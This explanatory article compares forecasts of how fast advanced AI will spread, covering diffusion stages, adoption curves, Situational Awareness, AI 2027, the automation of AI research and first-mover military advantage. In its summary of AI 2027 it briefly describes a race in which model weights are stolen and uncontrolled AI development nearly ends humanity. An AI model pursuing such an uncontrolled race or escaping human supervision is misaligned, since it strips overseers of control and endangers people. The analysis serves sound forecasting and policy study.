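# Competing forecasts of how fast advanced AI will spread through the economy and national security

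## What the forecasts are about and who makes them

Economists, security analysts and technology executives are trying to predict how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will change countries' economic output and military power. Some expect general AI within a few years, with rapid and decisive consequences. Others expect AI to spread sector by sector, at the pace organisations change. A third group compares the present boom with the dot-com bubble, when investors bid up internet companies in the late 1990s and lost heavily after 2000.

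General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters differ on how capable AI must be to qualify, so a predicted date is hard to interpret without the forecaster's definition. Many also regard AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, as electricity did.

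### Capability, use and effect

A forecast about AI can concern what the systems can do, how much people use them, or how that use affects economic output or military power. Commentators often don't distinguish between these when they discuss how fast "AI" is moving, though the three can move at very different speeds.

Suppose a model can flag unusual clauses in commercial leases as reliably as a junior lawyer. Its developer can measure this capability in an afternoon, using a few hundred leases whose problems are already known. If a law firm buys a licence for all its staff, a survey would count the firm as an adopter. But an associate may still read every lease in full, a partner may still check the associate's work, and the firm may still bill by the hour, so that its output per lawyer hardly changes. A second firm reorganises around the model. It charges a fixed price per lease, has one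 lawyer check only the flagged clauses, and takes on small landlords who could not afford it before. An economist would find more legal work done per lawyer at this firm, but the firm had to change its prices, staffing and clientele to achieve that, and nobody could have predicted from tests of the model whether it would make those changes.

Diffusion means the spread of a technology's actual use through firms, governments and armed forces, as distinct from its invention or its first products. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion, and Paul Ohm illustrated their scheme with a legal example when he reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026. A new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the widespread adoption of that tool by law firms is diffusion.

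Narayanan and Kapoor split the process further, into four stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan matched a kind of evidence to each stage: benchmarks for the model's capabilities, "uplift" studies (which compare people's work with and without a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage, in which organisations adapt. Evidence from one stage is weak evidence about the next. His example is that a law firm learns little from AI's ability to pass the bar exam, because lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

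Even a firm that reorganises may not leave its clients better off. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes three bottlenecks between AI capability and accessible legal services. The first is that rules on who may practise law can keep consumers from using the tools. The other two, as summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), are adversarial dynamics and the errors of human oversight. As an example of adversarial dynamics, both sides in a lawsuit might draft twice as many motions without either gaining an advantage. "Output" therefore needs a definition too, since the number of legal documents per lawyer can rise without improving the results clients care about.

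Armed forces show a similar gap. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, observes that over some fifty years of hopes for autonomous weapons, military organisations came to depend more on information systems while their coordination problems grew and their long wars became more frustrating. The number of systems in service is therefore a poor measure of military power, though this doesn't show that the systems did harm, as the same forces might have fared worse without them. Use can also lag behind capability, which Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, blamed on slow bureaucracies, slow procurement and military cultures that resist uncomfortable change.

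### How many use it, and for how much

Use has two dimensions. One is the share of people or organisations that use AI at all. The other is intensity of use: how much of its work an adopter does with AI. In Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but AI assists only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which he translates into a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The arithmetic behind such estimates is simple:

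productivity gain ≈ share of hours worked with AI × gain per assisted hour

His two ranges imply a gain of about 25% per assisted hour (0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%). The whole sevenfold spread in the result comes from uncertainty about hours. The calculation does not use the headline figure of 40%. These numbers are early, and use of the technology has kept growing, but the formula works at any level of use. It explains how one analyst can report very fast adoption and another almost no economic effect for the same year.

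What people use AI for matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide to their own position, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, supports their slogan "deployment is not diffusion" with two examples. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors reported using AI, but that majority includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The guide also reports that nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of people on ChatGPT used them on any given day.

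But the guide also reports that use of the thinking mode rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a switch that chose the mode automatically. Vendors can quickly remove some barriers to use by changing a product's settings, although barriers that come from habits and institutions take years to change.

### The adoption curve

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve: slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few potential adopters remain. The usual formula for it is the logistic function:

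A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The rate r sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest.

The standard case is American farming. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed, state by state and district by district, and so reduced a mass of regional differences to three numbers: when the process began, how fast it went and where it stopped. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, gave a handy reading of the rate. At r = 1, adoption climbs from 12% to 88% in four years, and at r = 0.5 the same climb takes eight. (With a ceiling below 100%, read these as percentages of the ceiling.)

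Profit explained much of the variation in all three numbers. Hybrids covered a tenth of the corn acreage in parts of Iowa by 1936, but in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The South was later partly because breeders had to develop suitable strains for each locality and seed companies went first to the largest markets, so good hybrids began to reach the South only in the mid-1940s. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100% of corn acreage in the Corn Belt, but their share had levelled off at roughly 30–60% in western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where the new seed was unprofitable on much of the land. Individual farmers were also cautious, and almost none planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. A survey of farmers would therefore have produced a different adoption curve from a survey of acres, just as surveys of firms and of working hours produce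 different curves for AI.

The formula is easy to misuse for forecasting because the early part of the curve contains very little information about the ceiling. The table shows two hypothetical technologies with the same rate, r = 0.5. One levels off at 30% of firms and has its midpoint at 6 years, and the other levels off at 90% and has its midpoint at 8.2 years.

| Year | Adoption, ceiling 30% | Adoption, ceiling 90% |
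|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 64.0% |

The two forecasts differ by 0.3 percentage points in year 2, too little for an ordinary business survey to detect, and by almost 38 points by year 10. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts can therefore both fit the first few years of data very well.

A second difficulty is that both the rate and the ceiling can change. Griliches noted in 1960 that better hybrids or better markets would raise the ceiling. Looking back on his 1957 paper, he wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve that treats adoption as a function of time, and that he had also tried a model in which adoption depends directly on profitability and increases as quality rises and prices fall. The objection is stronger for AI than it was for corn, since AI improves from one year to the next. The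 logistic curve describes the spread of past technologies well but is a much weaker guide to one that is still changing quickly.

### Webster's three camps

The labels that security analysts use for this dispute come partly from Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Webster (2025) divided the people who work on AI and national security into three camps in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, published in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*.

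Sprinters believe that general AI, which Webster defines as human-level intelligence, is close. They expect it to set off self-reinforcing gains in productivity and to give the country that gets there first a lasting and probably permanent advantage. Webster counts Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk among them. He points out that these men stand to gain if others share their belief, but he thinks it a mistake to dismiss the camp for that reason. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, is a sprinter because of his technical assessment and his wariness of the Chinese Communist Party's secrecy. Recent progress has also repeatedly exceeded experts' forecasts. Webster finds few sprinters in China, though the AI company DeepSeek is an important exception.

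By his account, marathoners are the dominant camp among experts in both countries. They include many Chinese technologists and a group of American China specialists: Harry Krejsa, William Hannas, Kyle Chan, Bill Drexel, Elsa B. Kania and Jordan Schneider. They expect large but incremental improvement that arrives unevenly in industries such as finance, insurance, health and transport. They expect no general AI by 2030, and possibly none ever. They also care more about running finished models for users (inference) than about training new ones.

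Skeptics think general AI is decades away, if it comes at all, and that the slow pace of real-world deployment resembles earlier technology bubbles. Webster's examples are Narayanan, Kapoor and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims. He includes the China analyst Dan Wang as a related case because Wang thinks Beijing may put political control ahead of innovation. Webster recommends the marathoners' approach for now.

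### Where the camps strain

Narayanan and Kapoor fit badly among the skeptics. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they ask readers not to take them for AI skeptics. They compare AI to electricity and describe their expectations for its impact on labour as being at the aggressive end of the range among economists who study it. They expect the transformation to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. By their reasoning, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make their forecast more or less convincing. This is the marathoners' argument with a long timeline. Webster still had some grounds for placing them among the skeptics, since they reject any sudden takeoff in AI capability and consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it.

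The dot-com comparison also covers less than it seems to. Investors can be right about a technology and still overpay for the companies selling it. The internet kept spreading after internet shares collapsed, so someone who expects AI shares to crash can also expect AI in every office by 2040, or even general AI by 2030.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because he shares the sprinters' urgency but not their forecast. In an interview recorded in July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he pressed for urgent action on the uneven but real breakthroughs already available and called it a strategic error to rely on a future "messianic" general AI. CNAS (2025) urged the United States to behave like a "strategic marathoner", arguing that the largest long-term benefits go to countries that get from invention to widespread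 adoption, which one could accept whether general AI arrives in 2028 or 2058.

It is therefore safer to sort positions by claim than by person. The near-term view is that general AI is likely within a few years and will have rapid, decisive effects. The gradual-adoption view is that effects will arrive sector by sector over years or decades, at the pace organisations can change. The bubble view is that spending and expectations have outrun what AI can do or earn. One person may hold parts of two views, and may be right about one part and wrong about another. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, also wrote a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor say the essay's predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo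 has conceded.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to separating the positions into parts like this. They regard their own view and that of *AI 2027* as whole worldviews, and warn that anyone who mixes pieces of the two risks inconsistency. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article of November 2025, the *AI 2027* side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth. But the warning against mixing the two views applies mainly to the link between AI's capability and the steps that follow. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team expects AI to begin improving itself in a recursive loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that present calculations about its limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply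 that many of those limits lie outside the AI systems, in regulation and institutions for example, so better design cannot remove them. Whether enough capability would overcome those limits is, like the other claims, open to evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

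## The case for general AI within a few years

The near-term view depends on four claims. AI becomes more capable as developers use more computing power and better methods. It then becomes capable enough to do AI research. Once AI does that research, progress speeds up. The first country to reach that point gains a lasting lead over its rivals. Each claim after the first assumes the one before it, so a reader can accept the first and still reject the conclusion.

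Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made all four claims in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and more or less any job that people can do remotely. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible." He also had money at stake, since he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*, Lawfare).

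### Counting orders of magnitude

The series opens with *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, which measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner adds growth in the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train a model to growth in algorithmic efficiency, and calls the total "effective compute". A method that gets the same result from a tenth of the compute adds one order of magnitude. The table gives his estimates in orders of magnitude.

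| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Because models had improved fairly predictably with effective compute, he expected another jump of about the same size, which he thought could produce AI that outperforms people with PhDs.

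The best guess of five orders of magnitude in four years, a 100,000-fold increase, is a little generous. Aschenbrenner put the long-run trend at about half an order of magnitude a year for compute and the same for algorithms, which gives four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, over four years. To reach five, compute or algorithms would have to grow faster than the trend. A training cluster costing more than $100 billion would be enough, but he called such a cluster only "plausible", while he thought one costing tens of billions very likely.

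A further kind of improvement doesn't fit on this scale. Aschenbrenner calls it "unhobbling", which means removing an obvious handicap so that a model can use abilities it already has. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the same underlying GPT-4 model completed 5% of a set of tasks in its raw form, 20% with the extra training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later training, tools and supporting software. Another handicap was that models in 2024 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which Aschenbrenner equated with a few minutes of human thought. He suspected that modest further training might extend this to the equivalent of months.

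He was right about the direction of progress. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Since OpenAI released o1, one of its "thinking" models, in December 2024, time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours.

The forecast was very uncertain. Developers had already used most of the good text on the internet, and Aschenbrenner saw a real chance that progress would stall and leave AI about as important as the internet. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the trend behind his forecast cannot last: spending cannot keep multiplying for long, chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once, and researchers will have found most of the easy algorithmic gains by 2030. If general AI has not arrived by then, the same reasoning implies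 a much longer wait.

### Kannegieter's obstacles, two years on

Kannegieter did not rule out general AI, but he thought Aschenbrenner had assumed away several problems that researchers were unlikely to solve by 2027. He first objected to the comparison between models and schoolchildren. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, but it also invented court cases, which a teenager asked to help with a legal brief would not. Putting models and teenagers on one scale of intelligence hides the weaknesses that stop a model from taking over a job. This objection has held up, and Aschenbrenner also expected AI to remain uneven, with superhuman coding ability but blind spots elsewhere.

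Kannegieter's argument that language models cannot reason has held up less well. He held that they match patterns in their training data and fail on unfamiliar problems. Part of his evidence was ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles that use no language. The best model scored 43% on it in July 2024, while people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original version of the test. Whether this is reasoning or very good pattern matching is still debatable, but a low score on this test no longer supports his argument.

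The shortage of data has weakened as an obstacle more in some fields than in others. Aschenbrenner hoped models could learn like AlphaGo, a program that mastered the game of Go by playing against itself. Kannegieter replied that most real tasks, unlike Go, have no clear winner. Computer code is a partial exception, because a program can test it and send the results back to the model. Kannegieter also pointed out that much of what experts know has never been written down. This is true of AI research too. Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a leading lab who kept proposing experiments, only for a senior colleague to say he could already predict the results. Aschenbrenner expects AI to acquire the same intuition by training on the outcomes of millions of experiments, but test scores don't settle whether it can.

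The remaining problem is reliability. An AI system doing research that invents a result and then builds on it will soon produce worthless work, even if most of its steps are sound. Kannegieter compared this to a self-driving car that is right 90% of the time, which nobody would get into. Developers currently have people supervise the AI, and how much research can speed up depends a good deal on the amount of supervision.

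### Why only the laboratories have to adopt it

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI progress can accelerate once AI automates AI research, even if hospitals, courts and ministries haven't adopted it. This is his main reply to people who expect slow effects, who usually point to such slow adopters. AI researchers do their work on a computer: they read papers, think of questions, write code for experiments, interpret the results and start again. He estimates that perhaps a thousand people across the leading labs did most of the work that advanced the best algorithms. Their employers also build the AI, so the first adopter is also the developer.

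Once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, a lab can run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, assuming a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute. The lab could also run fewer copies at higher speed. He says the exact numbers matter little, since even a far smaller automated workforce would be much larger than the human one. The automated researchers would then work on whatever still limited AI, including the software for robots.

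This argument is a good answer to the claim that slow adoption will prevent faster research, but it is much less relevant to economic output. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might keep human doctors and lawyers in their jobs long after AI could do the work better, and that this would hold down growth in measured GDP. The labs also depend partly on ordinary customers to help pay for data centres. If businesses are slow to buy AI and investors lose patience, research slows too.

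To use the AI tools of 2024, firms had to do a lot of tedious work changing their procedures and building software around them. Situational Awareness predicts a "drop-in remote worker" that needs none of this. It would join a company like a new employee, read the internal documents, use the same software, answer messages and work independently for weeks to finish a project. It might arrive while firms were still struggling to fit in the older tools, so the economic gain could come as a sudden jump.

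A drop-in AI worker would remove the cost of installation, but it would not change a law firm's fee structure or who may legally sign a prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor include these among the limits that lie outside the AI. Drop-in workers would therefore remove only some of the obstacles behind the slow-adoption argument, and the share they remove will differ a lot between, say, software and medicine.

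### The story in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present the argument as a story with specific dates. They call much of it guesswork, but the detail makes it easy to follow how each event leads to the next.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, spends 2025 building the largest data centres in the world. It trains a model called Agent-1 to be especially good at AI research, because automating more of its own research lets the company move faster. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. Agent-1 is still poor at long tasks, and AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

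This success makes Agent-1 worth stealing, because anyone who copied its weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, could speed up their own research by nearly as much. OpenBrain can keep out ordinary criminals but has hardly begun to defend itself against governments. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its models are six months behind. In mid-2026 it begins to nationalise its AI research and pool its companies' computers.

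In *AI 2027*, each model helps build the next. By mid-2027, Agent-2 and Agent-3 have automated most of OpenBrain's research. The work runs at ten times its unaided pace and produces Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. The story has two endings: the developers either slow down for safety and AI turns out very well, or they keep racing and humanity nearly dies out.

Almost everything in the second half of the story follows from the jump from 1.5 times to ten times the normal pace. If the multiplier stopped at two, the story's politics would be quite different.

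### Would automated research keep accelerating?

Situational Awareness explains why a million times more research effort would not make research a million times faster. Researchers need computers to run experiments, and automated researchers would have no more computers than their human predecessors. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck, but he argues that better researchers would waste less compute. They would find bugs before starting a run, predict which experiments were worth doing and test ideas at small scale first. Even the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on only eight chips for a few days. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding silly bugs, getting things right the first time and running only informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He concludes that a tenfold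 speedup in research is realistic.

Aschenbrenner found a counter-argument from his friend James Bradbury compelling. The tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers at universities contribute little to progress at the leading labs. If the number of researchers were what mattered, they should contribute more, so perhaps the constraint is compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other things and did not know the labs' unpublished methods. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI without pulling far ahead. Neither example is a clean test, because researchers, compute and inside knowledge all vary together.

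Diminishing returns are the other difficulty, and here the argument becomes mathematical. Let A stand for the efficiency of algorithms and E for all the research effort so far. Economists often assume that

A ∝ E^r

where r measures how well further effort pays. Suppose AI does the research. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so the supply of effort grows in proportion to A. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the initial burst fades. Aschenbrenner reckons that efficiency rose 100-fold over four years while a leading lab's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. That implies r = 2, comfortably above the threshold.

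But training compute also grew about 100-fold over four years on Aschenbrenner's own trendline, and his estimate attributes the whole gain in algorithmic efficiency (A) to staff. If staff and experimental compute matter equally, then A ∝ (staff × compute)^k. Their product grew 10 × 100 = 1,000-fold while efficiency grew 100-fold, so k = 2/3. If AI then multiplies the researchers while compute stays fixed, the exponent is 2/3, which is below 1, and progress slows. Aschenbrenner would object that efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Both factors then grow with A, so the exponents add up to 4/3, which is above 1, and progress accelerates.

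The equal weights are only an assumption, but the calculation shows that the disagreement is about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. The feedback loop probably sustains itself if they can, and probably doesn't if the important discoveries only show up at full scale. Even then, Aschenbrenner expects the size of the new workforce to produce one large burst of progress, which could be enough to change the world without lasting acceleration.

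### What the evidence shows so far

AI already does a large share of the coding at the companies that build it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei wrote that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, described engineers and researchers handing AI larger and more complex pieces of work. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and Clark is a co-founder, so both are well informed but have a stake in the matter. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, writing that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry".

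The same month, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise what Claude does, so the figure is not the share of work that has been automated. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure.

Even full automation of 26% would have a modest effect. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, and everything else stays the same, then

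speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did its share of the work instantly, the formula would reduce to 1/(1 − p), where p is that share. The speed-up would be about 1.35 times at 26% and 5 times at 80%. Most of the gain comes from automating the last human tasks. The table applies the formula to the published forecasts.

| Forecast | Speed-up | Share AI would have to do instantly |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, early 2026 | 1.5 times | 33% |
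| Situational Awareness, 2026/27 | 1.5–2 times | 33–50% |
| Situational Awareness, 2027/28 | 3 times or more | 67% or more |
| Situational Awareness, 2028/29 | 10 times or more | 90% or more |

Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate over 90% of the job in 2027/28. Under the formula, that could give a tenfold speed-up, but he forecasts only threefold or more because humans would still do some of the work and so many automated researchers would be hard to coordinate.

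Supervision lowers the estimate for Anthropic. If checking Claude's work takes a quarter as long as doing it would have, then s = 4 and the speed-up falls to about 1.24. But Claude presumably also helps with the other 74%. If it makes that part go 1.2 times as fast, the total rises to about 1.47. Some of the work Claude leads may be work that nobody would have done by hand, which raises the share without replacing any human effort. The 26% figure is compatible with a range of speed-ups, most well short of what the second half of *AI 2027* requires.

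The rise from under 1% to 26% in about half a year is the more striking fact. If it continued at a similar rate, the share would soon reach the range where the formula rises steeply. It might equally slow once Claude has taken over the tasks that are easiest to check. Results would be better evidence than shares of work, but the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat.

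Clark reproduced a statement whose signatories included chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. They wanted governments to develop ways to deliberately slow that progress. This request suggests that they aren't only advertising, though Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, points out that safety regulation also burdens their smaller competitors.

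### Would the first country keep its lead?

Amodei has described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and according to Quartz, he sees such a concentration of capability as a strategic problem first and a moral one second. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. He adds that a few months might be enough if the acceleration were very rapid. In that war, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were some 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000.

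The size of the advantage depends heavily on how much progress accelerates. A six-month lead equals five years of progress at today's rate if the pace is ten times faster than now, but only about eight months if it is 1.35 times today's pace. New weapons also have to be manufactured and deployed, which Aschenbrenner argues would happen through an industrial explosion in which robots build more robots.

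Nuclear weapons are a harder problem for the argument, since a country that is decades behind can still destroy its enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even this. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and cheap interceptors could stop the rest. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. He argues that an attacker could never test such an operation realistically, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

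A simple calculation supports Fearon. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, and each attempt were independent, it would destroy them all only about 13% of the time. The attacker's chances would be better if a single cyberattack could disable the whole arsenal, which is why the disconnected systems on Fearon's list matter so much. His case is the more persuasive one for states with large, well-protected arsenals, but it gives other countries little reason to feel secure.

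Aschenbrenner's argument could be dangerous even if he is wrong about the technology, because a state might still act on its fears. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Miles Brundage shares much of the near-term view and expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. He warns that a government convinced its deterrent was about to fail could feel it had to strike first. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which nobody knows how far ahead anyone is, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer.

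Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero and argues that machines cannot supply the judgement that military command depends on. But he defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognition in all areas. The feedback loop requires much less than that, only an AI that can do a machine-learning engineer's job.

The lead could also prove short, for reasons Aschenbrenner himself gives. He wrote in 2024 that China could make adequate AI chips with older manufacturing methods, and that in the previous decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China could also steal whatever else it needed. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quotes his prediction that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026,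 but the prediction is hard to check because a successful theft might never become public.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a more visible measure of the gap between developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1, a rival to the o1 model that OpenAI had released the month before. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a similar model in-house for months. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. American developers were clearly still ahead, though a gap in points does not translate directly into months. The first-mover argument is also mostly about the models labs use internally, which cannot be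 judged from published ones.

To make its lead permanent, the leader must therefore use its head start, for example to disarm or coerce its rival, before the rival goes through the same acceleration. A lead is also easier to keep if the rival is not trying hard to catch up. Webster found little public evidence in 2025 that Beijing regarded an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of China's reportedly stood unused. But he also cites the China specialist Julian Gewirtz, who notes that China may be pursuing AGI covertly. An American official who takes that possibility seriously has reason to hurry even if the public evidence doesn't change.

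## The case for gradual adoption, sector by sector

The gradual-adoption view is mostly about hospitals, law firms, factories and ministries, which must adopt AI before it can change a whole economy. By contrast, only a few laboratories need to adopt AI for it to speed up AI research. The view's best-known statement is the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The "normal" in the title means comparable to electricity or the internet.

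The essay is a recommendation as well as a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, so they want some of the slowness they predict. They exclude military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Their conclusions about hospitals and companies may therefore not hold for armed forces.

### Methods, applications and adoption

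Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention, innovation and diffusion each move at their own speed. They picture progress in AI methods as a ladder. On each higher rung, a programmer needs less effort to get a computer to do something new. Machine learning, for example, let programmers supply examples instead of writing out rules. On a hypothetical top rung, general AI would do everything and nobody would have to build applications. Translation is already close to this, since language models have made a translation tool almost trivial to build.

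Self-driving cars are their main example of why this won't happen everywhere. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within a few hours. Self-driving software improved through a similar loop, in which better software could handle more realistic roads, and driving on them gave developers better data for improving the software. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much harder each round of driving could be than the last.

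Ordinary offices have a milder version of this problem. Unwritten knowledge is an obstacle there too, and firms are reluctant to give private data to AI companies. Developers may therefore have to learn separately in each sector, or even each firm. Slow adoption then also slows the development of applications, because developers have less experience to learn from.

### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors do serious harm. With colleagues, they had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, make an insurance claim or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none used modern methods such as the Transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because developers find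 it harder to anticipate how a complex model will fail. Some of it may not be a lag, because an agency has little reason to switch if a simple formula predicts people's behaviour about as well as a complex model.

Epic, an American medical-records company, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing it was in effect relying on doctors having already suspected the condition. A hospital that hears about this will want to run its own trial before buying another model, however good the published results are.

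Regulators often enforce such caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. But governments can relax these limits when they want faster adoption. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed its high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

Caution doesn't explain every case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out in his World Bank slides that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doubts that the forecasts changed because anyone found something radiologists do better than AI. If he is right, a forecaster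 can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still mispredict its effect on a job.

Some barriers to adoption have nothing to do with AI. The guide in AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous and obvious costs of not modernising. The guide also notes that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks AI is good at, so regulation or another outside constraint is now often the bottleneck in a workflow.

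### What test scores leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks, like the bar exam, are a weak guide to real work. Testers can easily score how well a model sorts legal requests by area of law, because each request has a correct answer. Automating the drafting of legal filings would change the profession far more, but drafts are hard to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the tasks that matter least for forecasting AI's spread.

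Their alternative is to try AI on real projects. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and others examined the claim and found that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, and had not checked whether the agents copied one of the many student operating systems available online. Even so, the reviewers counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

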